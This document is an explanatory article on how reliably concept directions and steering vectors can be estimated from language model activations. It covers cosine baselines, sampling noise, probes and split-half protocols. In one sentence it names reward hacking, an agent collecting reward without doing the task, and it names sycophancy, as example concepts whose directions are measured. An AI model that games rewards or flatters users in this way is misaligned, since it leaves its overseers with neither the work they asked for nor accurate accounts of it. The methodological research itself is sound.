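# How reliable are directions estimated from neural network activations?

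## What is an estimated direction, and what would make it reliable?

A large language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, an activation has 4,096 coordinates, and few of them mean anything on their own. Much of the research on what models represent therefore looks for directions, which are combinations of many coordinates along which activations shift when a text is, say, honest rather than deceptive. The assumption that concepts correspond to such directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

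Any direction of this sort is an estimate. A researcher chooses a few dozen or a few thousand texts, runs them through the model, records the activations, and computes from them a single unit vector to represent the concept. Different texts would have produced a different vector. In published measurements, the vector changes anywhere from hardly at all to almost completely, and its numbers alone don't show whether it is stable.

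### From pairs of texts to a vector

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in the target concept and, ideally, in nothing else. For sentiment, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used pairs of short messages on a shared topic, one pleased and one annoyed, with 100 pairs over 25 topics in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba. An invented example is "The bus was early again, lovely" and "The bus was late again, typical". It is hard to vary only the target concept. Even these two messages differ in more than sentiment, since one bus is early and the other late.

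A message has many tokens and the model has many layers, so the researcher must decide which activation represents the whole text. The last token is a common choice because, in most language models, it is the only position at which the network has processed the whole text. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, wrote their sentences so that the contrast falls on that token ("a person is happy", "a person is sad"). Researchers can also average the activations over all the tokens. Said and colleagues tried both methods at every layer.

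An estimated direction depends on both the concept and the opposite it is contrasted with. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 concepts and treated each concept and its opposite as a unit, reasoning that the same concept can yield different vectors when paired with different opposites. One of their pairs contrasts genuine pursuit of a goal with reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward without doing the task. Contrasting genuine pursuit of a goal with laziness would presumably give a different vector.

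The simplest way from activations to a direction is the difference of means. Write hᵢ⁺ for the activation on the pleased message of pair i and hᵢ⁻ for the activation on the annoyed one. Then, over n pairs,

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

and dividing v by its own length gives the estimated direction. Suppose activations had only three coordinates, and two pairs gave the differences (2, 0, −1) and (1, 1, −1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5, −1), and at unit length this becomes about (0.80, 0.27, −0.53). Pairing does not enter into the result, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes this point and adds that pairing does matter once one asks how well the individual differences agree with their mean. Its other benefit is balance: with buses on both sides, whatever the model computes about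 buses largely cancels.

A probe is a linear classifier trained to separate the two classes from their activations. It computes a score w·h + b for each activation h, and training adjusts the probe weight vector w and the constant b until the scores fit the labels. Researchers use probes to test whether a layer carries some piece of information and to monitor a running model for it. Scherbakov and colleagues use "probing" more loosely, for projecting activations onto a difference of means without training a classifier. A difference of means runs from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. A probe's weights also depend on how the activations scatter around those centres, so the two vectors need not be parallel.

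A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations while the model runs, in order to change the output:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, added differences of means at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed. Any vector used this way is called a steering vector, however it was computed. It is usually a difference of means, but it can be a probe's weight vector. Steering gives causal evidence because changing the activations changes what the model writes, whereas a probe's accuracy shows only that the activations and the labels are correlated.

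### Cosine similarity and the level of chance

To compare two directions researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two pair differences in the toy example have a cosine of 0.77.

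That would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but in thousands it would be far outside what random vectors produce. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why. If we rotate the axes so that one of two unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and if the vector is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, each square has the same average, 1/d. The cosine between two random directions therefore averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d. This is 0.58 for d = 3 and 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096, where two random vectors are typically within a degree or so of a right angle.

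*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution of the cosine between two random vectors and notes that more than 99.7% of pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, which at 4,096 dimensions means between −0.047 and 0.047. The range is wider for models with fewer dimensions, and at 2,560 it extends to 0.059 on either side of zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero for models of 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, which is incorrect at the lower end of that range.

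The larger problem is that real activations are far from isotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of activations from a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. At the same layer, two components, the fewest the paper's procedure allowed, accounted for 98% of the variance across 4,096 coordinates.

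The high average cosine comes largely from an offset that all activations share, and subtracting one mean from another removes that offset. In one of their models, Zeng and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.75 between text activations, which fell to 0.17 after they rescaled the activations and removed the common centre. Their differences of means were the same with or without the centring. Subtraction does not remove the effect of concentrated variance. If activations vary mainly along a handful of directions, the errors in any average of them can too, so two estimates may agree or disagree by far more than 1/√d for reasons unrelated to the concept.

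In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed a difference of means from contrast pairs about sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear). They used activations from layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, which have 5,120 coordinates. They then drew 320 comparison directions in each of three ways and computed the cosine between each one and the original direction.

| How the comparison direction arises | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share of draws at 0.5 or above |
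|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
| At random from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| From the same pairs, with the sign of each pair's difference set by a coin toss | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The top row matches 1/√5,120. The middle row is close to 1/√8, or 0.354, as expected if the original direction lies almost entirely within those eight dimensions. The coin-toss directions give the cosines furthest from zero because the individual differences lie largely along one common line. Reversing some of them shortens the average but leaves it near that line, and rescaling to unit length then removes the difference in length. Luo and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, adding more pairs does not narrow this spread. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore about twenty standard deviations from zero when compared with isotropic random directions,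 but less than one when compared with random directions in the dominant subspace. The isotropic figure is only a minimum threshold, and exceeding it rules out very little.

Plain cosine can also understate how similar two directions are. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes for truthfulness in a space of 8,192 dimensions where the data effectively occupy fewer than 100. The thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary add noise to the probe weights without affecting how the probes classify, and this noise can hide real alignment. The remedy is to weight the dot product by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, replacing u·v with uᵀΣv, and to compute the two lengths the same way. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one domain classified in another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

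### Reliable, but of what?

Psychologists who build tests distinguish reliability from validity, and the same distinction applies to estimated directions. A direction's reliability is the expected cosine between two independent estimates of it, made with the same method at a stated sample size. A direction is valid if it represents the concept it is labeled with. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which applies both terms to tests of AI models, gives the example of a sycophancy test that actually measures politeness. Such a test could return the same score every time and still not be valid.

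Said and colleagues found a sentiment direction that was consistent across topics but nearly identical to a direction for message length. They computed the length direction by contrasting pairs whose messages were longer than the median with pairs whose messages were shorter. At layer 2 of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, with Yoruba messages and activations averaged over all tokens, sentiment directions from separate halves of the selection topics agreed at 0.943. The sentiment direction also had a cosine of 0.997 with the length direction, apart from sign, presumably because one side of the pairs was wordier than the other. Anyone picking layers by agreement alone would have chosen this layer and reported an excellent sentiment vector. The researchers excluded every layer whose overlap with length reached 0.15, but this check doesn't cover other confounds.

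Two estimates of a direction can agree without being specific enough to the concept to justify its label. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimates directions for emotions in a speech model from one half of ten speakers and compares them with directions from the other half. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, but the cosine between anger and surprise was nearly as high, at 0.60. For sadness, the cosine between the two halves exceeded the cosine with the closest other emotion by 0.58. The cosine between repeated estimates should therefore be reported alongside cosines with related concepts, and a comparison with random vectors cannot replace these.

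A reliable vector is not necessarily valid, but if estimating a vector again would give a quite different result, the two estimates cannot both be close to the concept's true direction. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research with language models, accordingly treats reliability as necessary but "empty" without validity. This seems right for claims about the direction itself. Whether an unstable vector can still sort texts or steer a model well enough to be useful is a separate question.

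### What changes between one estimate and the next

Repeating the measurement sounds simpler than it is. In surveys of chatbots, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains, the same prompt can bring different answers, because the model samples its words at random and the provider may update it without notice. Activations on a fixed text have no such randomness. Feed the same messages into the same model and, apart from rounding in the arithmetic, the same vector comes back. A repeat is informative only if something changes, and there are several things to change:

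- The sampled examples. Other topics, or other writers, would have given other pairs. For a difference of means the variance from this source shrinks in proportion to one over the number of sampled texts, a result that *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves for one common design.
- The wording of the prompts. The framing, meaning the words placed around the task text, can change while the task stays put. Scherbakov and colleagues passed the same stories through five templates to see whether the vectors moved.
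- The estimator. This covers the choice between a difference of means and a probe, the probe's settings, and its seed, the number that fixes the random choices in fitting. A fully converged logistic regression with a standard penalty has only one solution, so there the seed hardly matters unless it also decides which examples go into training. The layer belongs here as well, since researchers often compute candidates at many layers and token positions and keep one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes. That selection is itself unstable: when Said and colleagues divided their topics in twenty different ways, their rule picked five different layers of one small Gemma model for English and twelve for Yoruba.
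- The model's training seed. The same architecture trained again on the same data, with other random choices, is a different network, and its coordinates need not correspond to those of the first.

Each of these gives its own reliability, and a high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the others, because whatever stays fixed between repeats counts as signal. In the speech model, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions came from shared speakers, and that part disappeared when the two directions were estimated from different speakers. Said and colleagues could not separate the effect of the writer from that of the topic, because each of their three writers per language covered a different block of topics, so changing the topics may also change the writer.

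A predicted direction comes from a theory, the model's weights or some other measurement, and is fixed before the estimate is computed. Noise in the estimate lowers the expected cosine between the two even when the prediction is exactly right, so a moderate cosine may reflect too few examples rather than a false theory.

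## How does sampling noise make two estimates disagree?

Suppose a researcher computes a difference of means from one set of contrast pairs, then repeats this with a second set of the same size and source, keeping everything else fixed. How much the two vectors differ depends on the number of pairs and how much individual pairs vary around their mean.

### The expected cosine

The two activations in pair i differ by dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. Over the population of possible pairs, dᵢ has mean δ and covariance matrix Σ. The target is the direction of δ, because an unlimited supply of pairs would reproduce it exactly. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and their sum, the trace tr(Σ), is the expected squared distance between dᵢ and δ.

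Averaging n independent pairs gives

v = δ + e,

where the error e averages zero. Averaging divides the variance of every coordinate by n, so the expected squared length of e is tr(Σ)/n. The squared length of the estimate is ‖δ‖² + 2δ·e + ‖e‖², and because the middle term averages zero, its expected value is

‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n.

A second estimate v′ = δ + e′ from fresh pairs has the same expected squared length. The dot product of the two estimates is ‖δ‖² + δ·e + δ·e′ + e·e′. The last three terms all average zero, since the two errors are independent, and only ‖δ‖² remains. Dividing the expected dot product by the expected squared length gives the approximate cosine between the two estimates:

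r ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n).

The same steps give the cosine between one estimate and the true direction. The dot product v·δ again averages ‖δ‖², but only one of the two vectors is noisy, so the cosine is about ‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n), which is √r. An estimate is therefore closer to the true direction than to another estimate. In many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to δ, so each estimate tilts away from the true direction, and two estimates tilt in unrelated directions.

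Both results are special cases of one rule. If two estimates have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, which may differ because one used more pairs, their expected cosine is about √(r₁r₂). The true direction counts as an estimate with a reliability of 1. The same relation holds in psychology's classical test theory, where the correlation between an observed score and the unobserved true score is the square root of the test's reliability (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, 2026).

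*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives the formula for r for unpaired prompts, assuming equal noise in every coordinate. In simulations over eleven settings, with expected cosines from about 0.16 to 0.99, the formula was off by at most 0.0015. Varshney also contrasted 256 harmful prompts with 256 harmless ones at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The formula predicted cosines of 0.978 to 0.994 between directions estimated from separate halves of the prompts, and the measured cosines were within 0.0008 of those predictions. Noise in real activations is very uneven across coordinates, but to a first approximation this doesn't affect the result, because the formula depends only on the total noise, tr(Σ).

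The test on real activations was easy for the formula to pass. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and were so far apart that directions estimated from two halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. For cosines in the middle of the range, Varshney's evidence for the formula comes from simulated noise.

Noise also makes an estimate longer on average. Its expected squared length is ‖δ‖²/r, so at r = 0.40 it is 2.5 times the true squared length. Using the length of a difference of means to measure a concept's strength therefore requires first subtracting tr(Σ)/n from the squared length. Varshney made this correction, but the prompts were so well separated that the length only fell from 61.43 to 61.33 within-class standard deviations.

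### What more pairs buy

Rearranging the formula for r gives

r / (1 − r) = n‖δ‖² / tr(Σ).

The right-hand side is proportional to n. With k times as many pairs, r/(1 − r) becomes k times as large, and solving for the new reliability gives

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to predict how lengthening a mental test changes its reliability. It reduces to 2r/(1 + r) for a doubling and r/(2 − r) for a halving. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) derives it in the same way for numerical scores, such as the difficulty of training examples. There, reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance, and averaging K repeated measurements divides the noise variance by K. For directions, ‖δ‖² replaces the variance of the true scores and tr(Σ)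 replaces the noise variance.

If directions from separate sets of 20 pairs have an expected cosine r of 0.40, then r/(1 − r) is 2/3 at 20 pairs, 4/3 at 40, 8/3 at 80 and 32/3 at 320.

| Pairs | r, cosine between two estimates | √r, cosine with the true direction | Angle to the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 51° |
| 40 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 41° |
| 80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 31° |
| 320 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 17° |

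The tangent of the angle in the last column is the length of the error divided by the length of δ. Halving this ratio takes four times as many pairs. When two estimates come from samples of different sizes, their expected cosine is √(r₁r₂), which is 0.60 for samples of 20 and 320 pairs. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the smaller sample, so enlarging the larger one without limit would raise the cosine only to 0.63.

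If we write n₀ for the ratio tr(Σ)/‖δ‖², the formula becomes r = n/(n + n₀), so n₀ is the number of pairs at which r reaches one half. In the example, n₀ is 30, so reaching r = 0.90 would take 270 pairs and reaching 0.95 would take 570.

This number can vary greatly within one model. In the smallest Gemma model that Said and colleagues tested, two last-token sentiment directions, each estimated from about 30 pairs, had a cosine of 0.852 in English and 0.101 in Yoruba, each at the layer chosen for that language. Taken at face value, these cosines imply an n₀ of about 5 for English and about 270 for Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is little more than a guess, because the 95% interval for its cosine runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which is consistent with any n₀ of about 70 or more. Measured curves of agreement against sample size are a better basis for choosing n than one such extrapolation.

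Varshney describes 0.994 as the agreement between two independent runs with 256 prompts per class, but the figure compares two halves, each with only 128 per class. By the doubling rule, two full runs of 256 per class would agree at about 0.997.

### When the pairs are not independent draws

The derivation assumes that the pairs are independent draws from one population. But Said and colleagues wrote four pairs on each topic, and pairs about the same topic, such as a bus service, presumably share part of their error. If half the noise variance is common to all pairs on a topic, averaging 28 pairs over seven topics reduces the noise only as much as averaging 11 independent pairs would. The formula should therefore use a count between the number of topics and the number of pairs.

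A topic that appears in both halves has the opposite effect. It gives the errors e and e′ a shared component, so their dot product no longer averages zero and the observed cosine overestimates the agreement on new topics. Said and colleagues avoided this by keeping all four pairs of a topic in the same half. For scores, Li and Ni similarly require that errors be independent between measurements and that no repeated measurement shift every unit at once. For directions, using a single writer or prompt template for a whole sample can cause such a shift, and adding pairs from the same source doesn't average it out.

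Two samples may also come from populations with different true means, δ₁ and δ₂. The expected cosine is then about cos(δ₁, δ₂) · √(r₁r₂). If the true directions for formal and informal messages have a cosine of 0.8, their estimates cannot exceed 0.8 on average, however many pairs are used. In the running example, with 80 pairs for each estimate, the expected cosine would be 0.58. Applying Spearman–Brown to 0.58 would wrongly predict that agreement keeps rising towards 1 with more pairs.

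The noise term has to include everything that would change if the experiment were repeated. When the classes are unpaired, the expected squared error is tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* analyses a common design in which the concept examples stay fixed and only the N random reference examples change between runs. The total variance of a difference of means is then tr(Σ₋)/N, which vanishes as N grows. This correctly measures the variation from redrawing the references, but it leaves out the error from the choice of concept examples. With 50 concept examples, 5,000 references and equal spread in both classes, about 99% of the expected squared error comes from the concept examples, so redrawing only the references would make the direction look far more stable than it is.

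### Effective dimension and the scatter of single splits

The formula for r gives the average cosine over pairs of samples. How far the cosine for a single pair is from r depends on how the noise is distributed across dimensions, which tr(Σ) does not measure.

The term responsible for most of the scatter is e·e′, the dot product of the two errors. It averages zero but has a typical size of √tr(Σ²)/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. An eigenvalue is the variance along one of the matrix's own axes. Dividing by the expected squared length of an error, tr(Σ)/n, gives the typical cosine between the two errors as 1/√D, with

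D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

This D is the effective dimension of the noise. If the noise is equally strong in all d coordinates, D equals d and 1/√D is the chance level for random vectors. If all the noise lies along one line, D is 1. Equivalently, D is one over the sum of the squared shares, where each share is the fraction of the total variance on one axis. If one axis holds half the variance, D is at most 4, no matter how many other dimensions share the rest.

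1/√D does not depend on the sample size, because averaging shrinks Σ without changing its shape. This is why the coin-toss directions of Luo and colleagues, which contain no consistent signal, stayed widely spread however many pairs went into them. When there is a signal, the standard deviation of the cosine between two estimates is roughly (1 − r)/√D, or somewhat more if noise also falls along δ. More pairs then reduce the standard deviation by raising r. At r = 0.40, it is about 0.01 for D = 4,096, 0.06 for D = 100 and 0.19 for D = 10. With D = 10, one split could easily give a cosine of 0.2 and the next 0.6.

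*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports fewer than 100 effective dimensions for whole activations. Here, Σ describes the pair differences, and matching the wording has already removed some of their variation, so D has to be estimated separately for them.

The definition also varies between papers. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) computes an "effective rank" from the entropy of the variance shares. For variances of 1.8 and 0.2, this gives 1.38, while the formula above gives 1.22. The difference can be much larger with more dimensions. If one axis holds half the variance and a thousand others divide the rest equally, the entropy version gives 63 and D is 4. Using 63 in 1/√D would give a typical cosine of 0.13 between two errors, but the correct value is 0.50.

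Researchers usually deal with noisy splits by averaging over many of them. Said and colleagues averaged over 100 partitions of the same fifteen topics. This removes the chance variation from how the pairs were divided, but not from which topics were sampled. When they changed which fifteen of their 25 topics they used for evaluation, Yoruba agreement in the smallest Gemma model ranged from −0.117 to 0.275, though part of that range arose because their rule selected different layers.

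Scatter also complicates the correction to full sample size, because 2r/(1 + r) is nonlinear and the result therefore depends on whether the splits are averaged before or after correction. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes a practice of correcting each split and then averaging, whereas *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* averages first and then corrects. For two splits with r = 0.2 and r = 0.8, the first method gives 0.61 and the second gives 0.67.

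The formula for r is also less accurate when D is small, because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the cosine itself. If the noise follows a bell curve along a single line at right angles to δ, with a total variance 1.5 times ‖δ‖², the formula gives 0.40, but the expected cosine, computed numerically, is 0.55. Doubling the sample raises the expected cosine to 0.67, while the Spearman–Brown formula, starting from 0.55, gives 0.71.

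The square-root relation holds more generally. For any noise distribution, the expected cosine between two independent estimates is exactly the squared length of the average unit vector. If that average vector points along δ, as it does when the noise is symmetric around δ, the expected cosine between an estimate and δ is exactly the square root of the reliability. In the single-line example, it is 0.74, the square root of 0.55.

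### The first principal component

Some researchers use the first principal component of the pair differences instead of the mean difference. This component is the direction along which the pair differences vary most, which is the eigenvector of their covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Its stability depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

The standard result is the Davis–Kahan theorem, which Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, restate in a form that needs only the eigenvalues of the true matrix. If θ is the angle between the true and the estimated first component, then

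sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Here Σ̂ is the covariance matrix computed from the sample, λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of the true matrix Σ, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. The denominator is called the eigengap. The bound is a worst case, and Yu and colleagues give an example in which the actual sine is half the bound.

In two dimensions, if the true variances are 3 and 1 with no correlation, and sampling error introduces a covariance of 0.2 between the axes, the first component turns by about 6°. The bound allows up to 12°. If the true variances are 3 and 2.8, the same error turns the first component by 32°, and the bound is uninformative because it only limits the sine of the angle to 2, and a sine can't exceed 1. In another example from Yu and colleagues, the true variances are 3 and 1, but the sample variances are just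 under 2 on the first axis and 2 on the second. Each is wrong by about half the gap, which is enough to swap the order of the axes and turn the first component by 90°.

Adding more pairs shrinks the numerator, typically in proportion to 1/√n, but does not shrink the gap. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, there is no unique first component for the estimates to approach.

A wide gap doesn't guarantee that the component represents the concept. When the pair differences keep their mean, the relevant matrix is Σ + δδᵀ, and the concept contributes a variance of ‖δ‖² along δ. The total noise variance in the running example is 30 times that. A nuisance direction at right angles to δ would outrank the concept if it held more than a thirtieth of the noise and its noise was uncorrelated with the noise along δ. With enough pairs, the first component would converge to the nuisance direction and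 become highly reliable, while the difference of means would still approach δ. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first, which removes the δδᵀ term from the matrix. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so two estimates need a common sign convention before their cosine is meaningful.

### Trained probes

Among trained probes, the clearest case is linear discriminant analysis, which is the best possible classifier when both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance. Its weight vector is

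w = Σ⁻¹δ,

with Σ here standing for the covariance within the classes. Inverting the matrix gives low weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. That helps classification, but it also magnifies the error in coordinates that hardly vary.

Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, and a researcher averages 100 pairs. The standard errors of the mean difference are 1 and 0.01, so nearly all the noise in a difference of means lies in the first coordinate. The probe divides each mean difference by the coordinate's variance, which changes the errors to 0.01 and 1, so nearly all the noise in its weights lies in the second coordinate. In general, the error in a weight is proportional to 1/√(nλ), where n is the number of pairs and λ is the coordinate's variance, so thousands of nearly constant dimensions can dominate the weight vector.

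This calculation assumes that the researcher knows the variances. Estimating them adds further error, because in a large space the smallest sample variances tend to be too small, which makes their inverses too large. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, as is normal, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse.

Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights. The simplest version replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + cI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and the constant c sets a minimum for every variance. With c = 1, both errors in the example become about 0.01. However, w now depends on the choice of c, and as c grows, its direction approaches that of the plain difference of means.

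The usual probes, logistic regression and support vector machines, have no such closed formula, but sampling noise affects them in a similar way. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that the variance of their weights also falls as 1/N. In its formula, the noise covariance is multiplied on both sides by the inverse of the curvature of the training loss. In directions where activations barely vary, the loss is almost flat apart from the penalty, so small changes in the data can move the weights a long way.

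In its experiments on tabular data, a stronger penalty lowered the variability, and the difference of means was the most stable estimator for a given amount of computation. But variability was measured as the summed variance of the coefficients, which a penalty can reduce by shortening the weight vector without making its direction any steadier. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, and by that measure Said and colleagues found lower split-half agreement for probe weights than for differences of means in all 23 of their comparisons.

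Weighting the cosine by Σ, as in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, makes this error the same size in every coordinate. It multiplies each coordinate's error by √λ, which turns 1/√(nλ) into 1/√n. In the example, errors of 0.01 and 1 both become 0.1, so the nearly constant coordinate no longer dominates the comparison.

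## How are split-half and bootstrap stability measured, and what do the numbers mean?

The formula for r uses the true mean difference δ and the noise variance tr(Σ), which a researcher with one set of contrast pairs doesn't know. A second, independent set of pairs would give r directly but would double the work, so researchers imitate one with the data they have. In the split-half method, they divide the pairs into halves and compare the directions from each. In the bootstrap method, they draw new samples with replacement from the same pairs and compare the resulting directions with the original. Both methods produce a cosine, but on different scales. For a difference of means with no consistent signal, the split-half cosine is typically about 0 and the bootstrap cosine about 0.71.

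### A split-half protocol

The sentiment study by Said and colleagues shows what a careful split-half measurement involves.

1. Write the pairs. Native speakers wrote four pairs on each of 25 topics, and the Hausa and Yoruba writers did not see the English texts.
2. Record the activations at every layer, both at the last token and averaged over all tokens. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and AfroLlama.
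3. Set aside ten topics for choosing a layer and fifteen for measuring agreement.
4. Divide a set of topics at random into two groups, keeping all four pairs on a topic together. Compute a difference of means from each group and take the cosine. Do this for 100 random divisions and average the results.
5. Apply step 4 to the ten selection topics at every layer. Keep the layer with the highest agreement, provided that its sentiment direction has an absolute cosine below 0.15 with a direction for message length.
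6. Apply step 4 to the other fifteen topics at that layer. Each division now compares 28 pairs with 32.
7. Compute an error bar by leaving out one topic at a time.

Step 3 uses separate topics because models have dozens of layers, and the highest of many noisy agreement scores tends to be too high. Measuring agreement again on new topics removes that bias.

Step 7 is called a jackknife. Let T₍₋ⱼ₎ be the agreement after removing topic j from all 100 divisions, and let T̄ be the average of these values over the m = 15 topics. The standard error is

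SE = √[ ((m − 1)/m) Σ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)² ].

The usual standard error of a mean would divide the sum by m(m − 1). The jackknife hardly shrinks the sum, because any two of the fifteen values share thirteen of their fourteen topics and so differ very little. A 95% interval extends 2.14 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In simulations where the true value was known, such intervals contained it between 93.3% and 99.7% of the time. The intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing the layer, because they treat that choice as fixed.

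### Agreement and accuracy in three languages

With last-token activations, agreement ranged from 0.737 to 0.870 in English, from 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and from 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. At the same layers, Said and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the 40 selection pairs and tested them on the 120 messages in the other 60 pairs. The table lists agreement first, then probe accuracy.

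| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 / 0.983 | 0.703 / 0.767 | 0.101 / 0.625 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 / 1.000 | 0.762 / 0.808 | 0.399 / 0.683 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 / 0.992 | 0.598 / 0.808 | 0.185 / 0.625 |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 / 0.967 | 0.589 / 0.867 | 0.329 / 0.742 |

Every probe beat chance (0.5), and the lowest 95% interval started at 0.542. Accuracy and agreement did not always rank the models the same way. In Hausa, for example, AfroLlama had the most accurate probe but the least reproducible direction.

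These agreement figures are for directions computed from about 30 pairs. A researcher would normally use all 60, and the reliability for E2B estimated with the Spearman–Brown formula then rises to 0.92 in English, 0.83 in Hausa and 0.18 in Yoruba. The cosines with the true direction would be about 0.96, 0.91 and 0.43. Said and colleagues use the same correction in a later comparison between text sources, but they caution that nobody has established its assumptions for these activations.

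Agreement falls as the number of tokens a model needs per word rises. That number averages about 1.1 in English, 1.8 to 2.0 in Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 in Yoruba. Three languages are too few to show a cause, and the choice of texts clearly matters too. At the same layers, machine translations of the English pairs into Yoruba gave higher last-token agreement than native Yoruba writing in all four models (0.453 against 0.185 in the 12B model, for example), while human translations into Yoruba gave lower agreement than native writing in all four. Agreement can therefore differ greatly between sets of texts in the same language, so a low figure applies only to the texts and model used to measure it.

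The length check in step 5 also affects which layer is chosen. Without it, the rule would have chosen the AfroLlama layer whose highly consistent Yoruba sentiment direction nearly coincided with the length direction. The study reports no value for Yoruba in AfroLlama with activations averaged over tokens, because no layer passed the check. Raising the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.20 admits a layer with an agreement of 0.385. Across cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.25, 16 of the 24 combinations of model, language and token method kept the same layer. The other eight changed layer, or had an eligible layer at some cut-offs and none at others.

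This check for confounds is weakest where directions are least reliable, because noise lowers the cosine between the estimated sentiment and length directions, so a confounded direction can pass. For example, if the true cosine were 0.5 and the two estimates had reliabilities of 0.18 and 0.50, the expected cosine would be 0.15.

### Why repeated splits are not replications

All 100 divisions use the same fifteen topics, so their cosines are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √100 understates the standard error. If the standard deviation were 0.1, for example, this calculation would give a standard error of 0.01. For Yoruba in E2B, the jackknife interval from −0.10 to 0.30 implies a standard error of about 0.09.

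Said and colleagues also checked their choice of topics by repeating the whole procedure with twenty different allocations of topics to selection and evaluation. With last-token activations, English ranked above Hausa and Hausa above Yoruba in all 77 cases where each language had an eligible layer. The same caution applies here because these cases reuse the same 100 pairs per language and the same four models. The researchers describe them as a test of sensitivity rather than replication.

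The repeated allocations still show how much the protocol's results vary. For English in the 12B model, with activations averaged over tokens, the original allocation gave an agreement of 0.473. This was the lowest of the twenty, whose median was 0.717, so reporting it alone would have badly understated the usual agreement. The selection rule also chose nine different layers across the twenty allocations.

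The gene-editing study *Directional coherence and effect magnitude in single-cell CRISPR perturbation responses* (Raju, 2026) distinguishes split-half agreement from replication. Raju represented the effect of switching a gene on or off as the average shift of the treated cells away from untreated ones, then randomly split the cells for each gene or gene combination in half 50 times and compared the two halves' average shifts. Raju treated the result only as a check on sampling precision. A real replication would use a different guide, the RNA sequence that leads the editing machinery to its target, because a second guide for the same gene should have the same effect.

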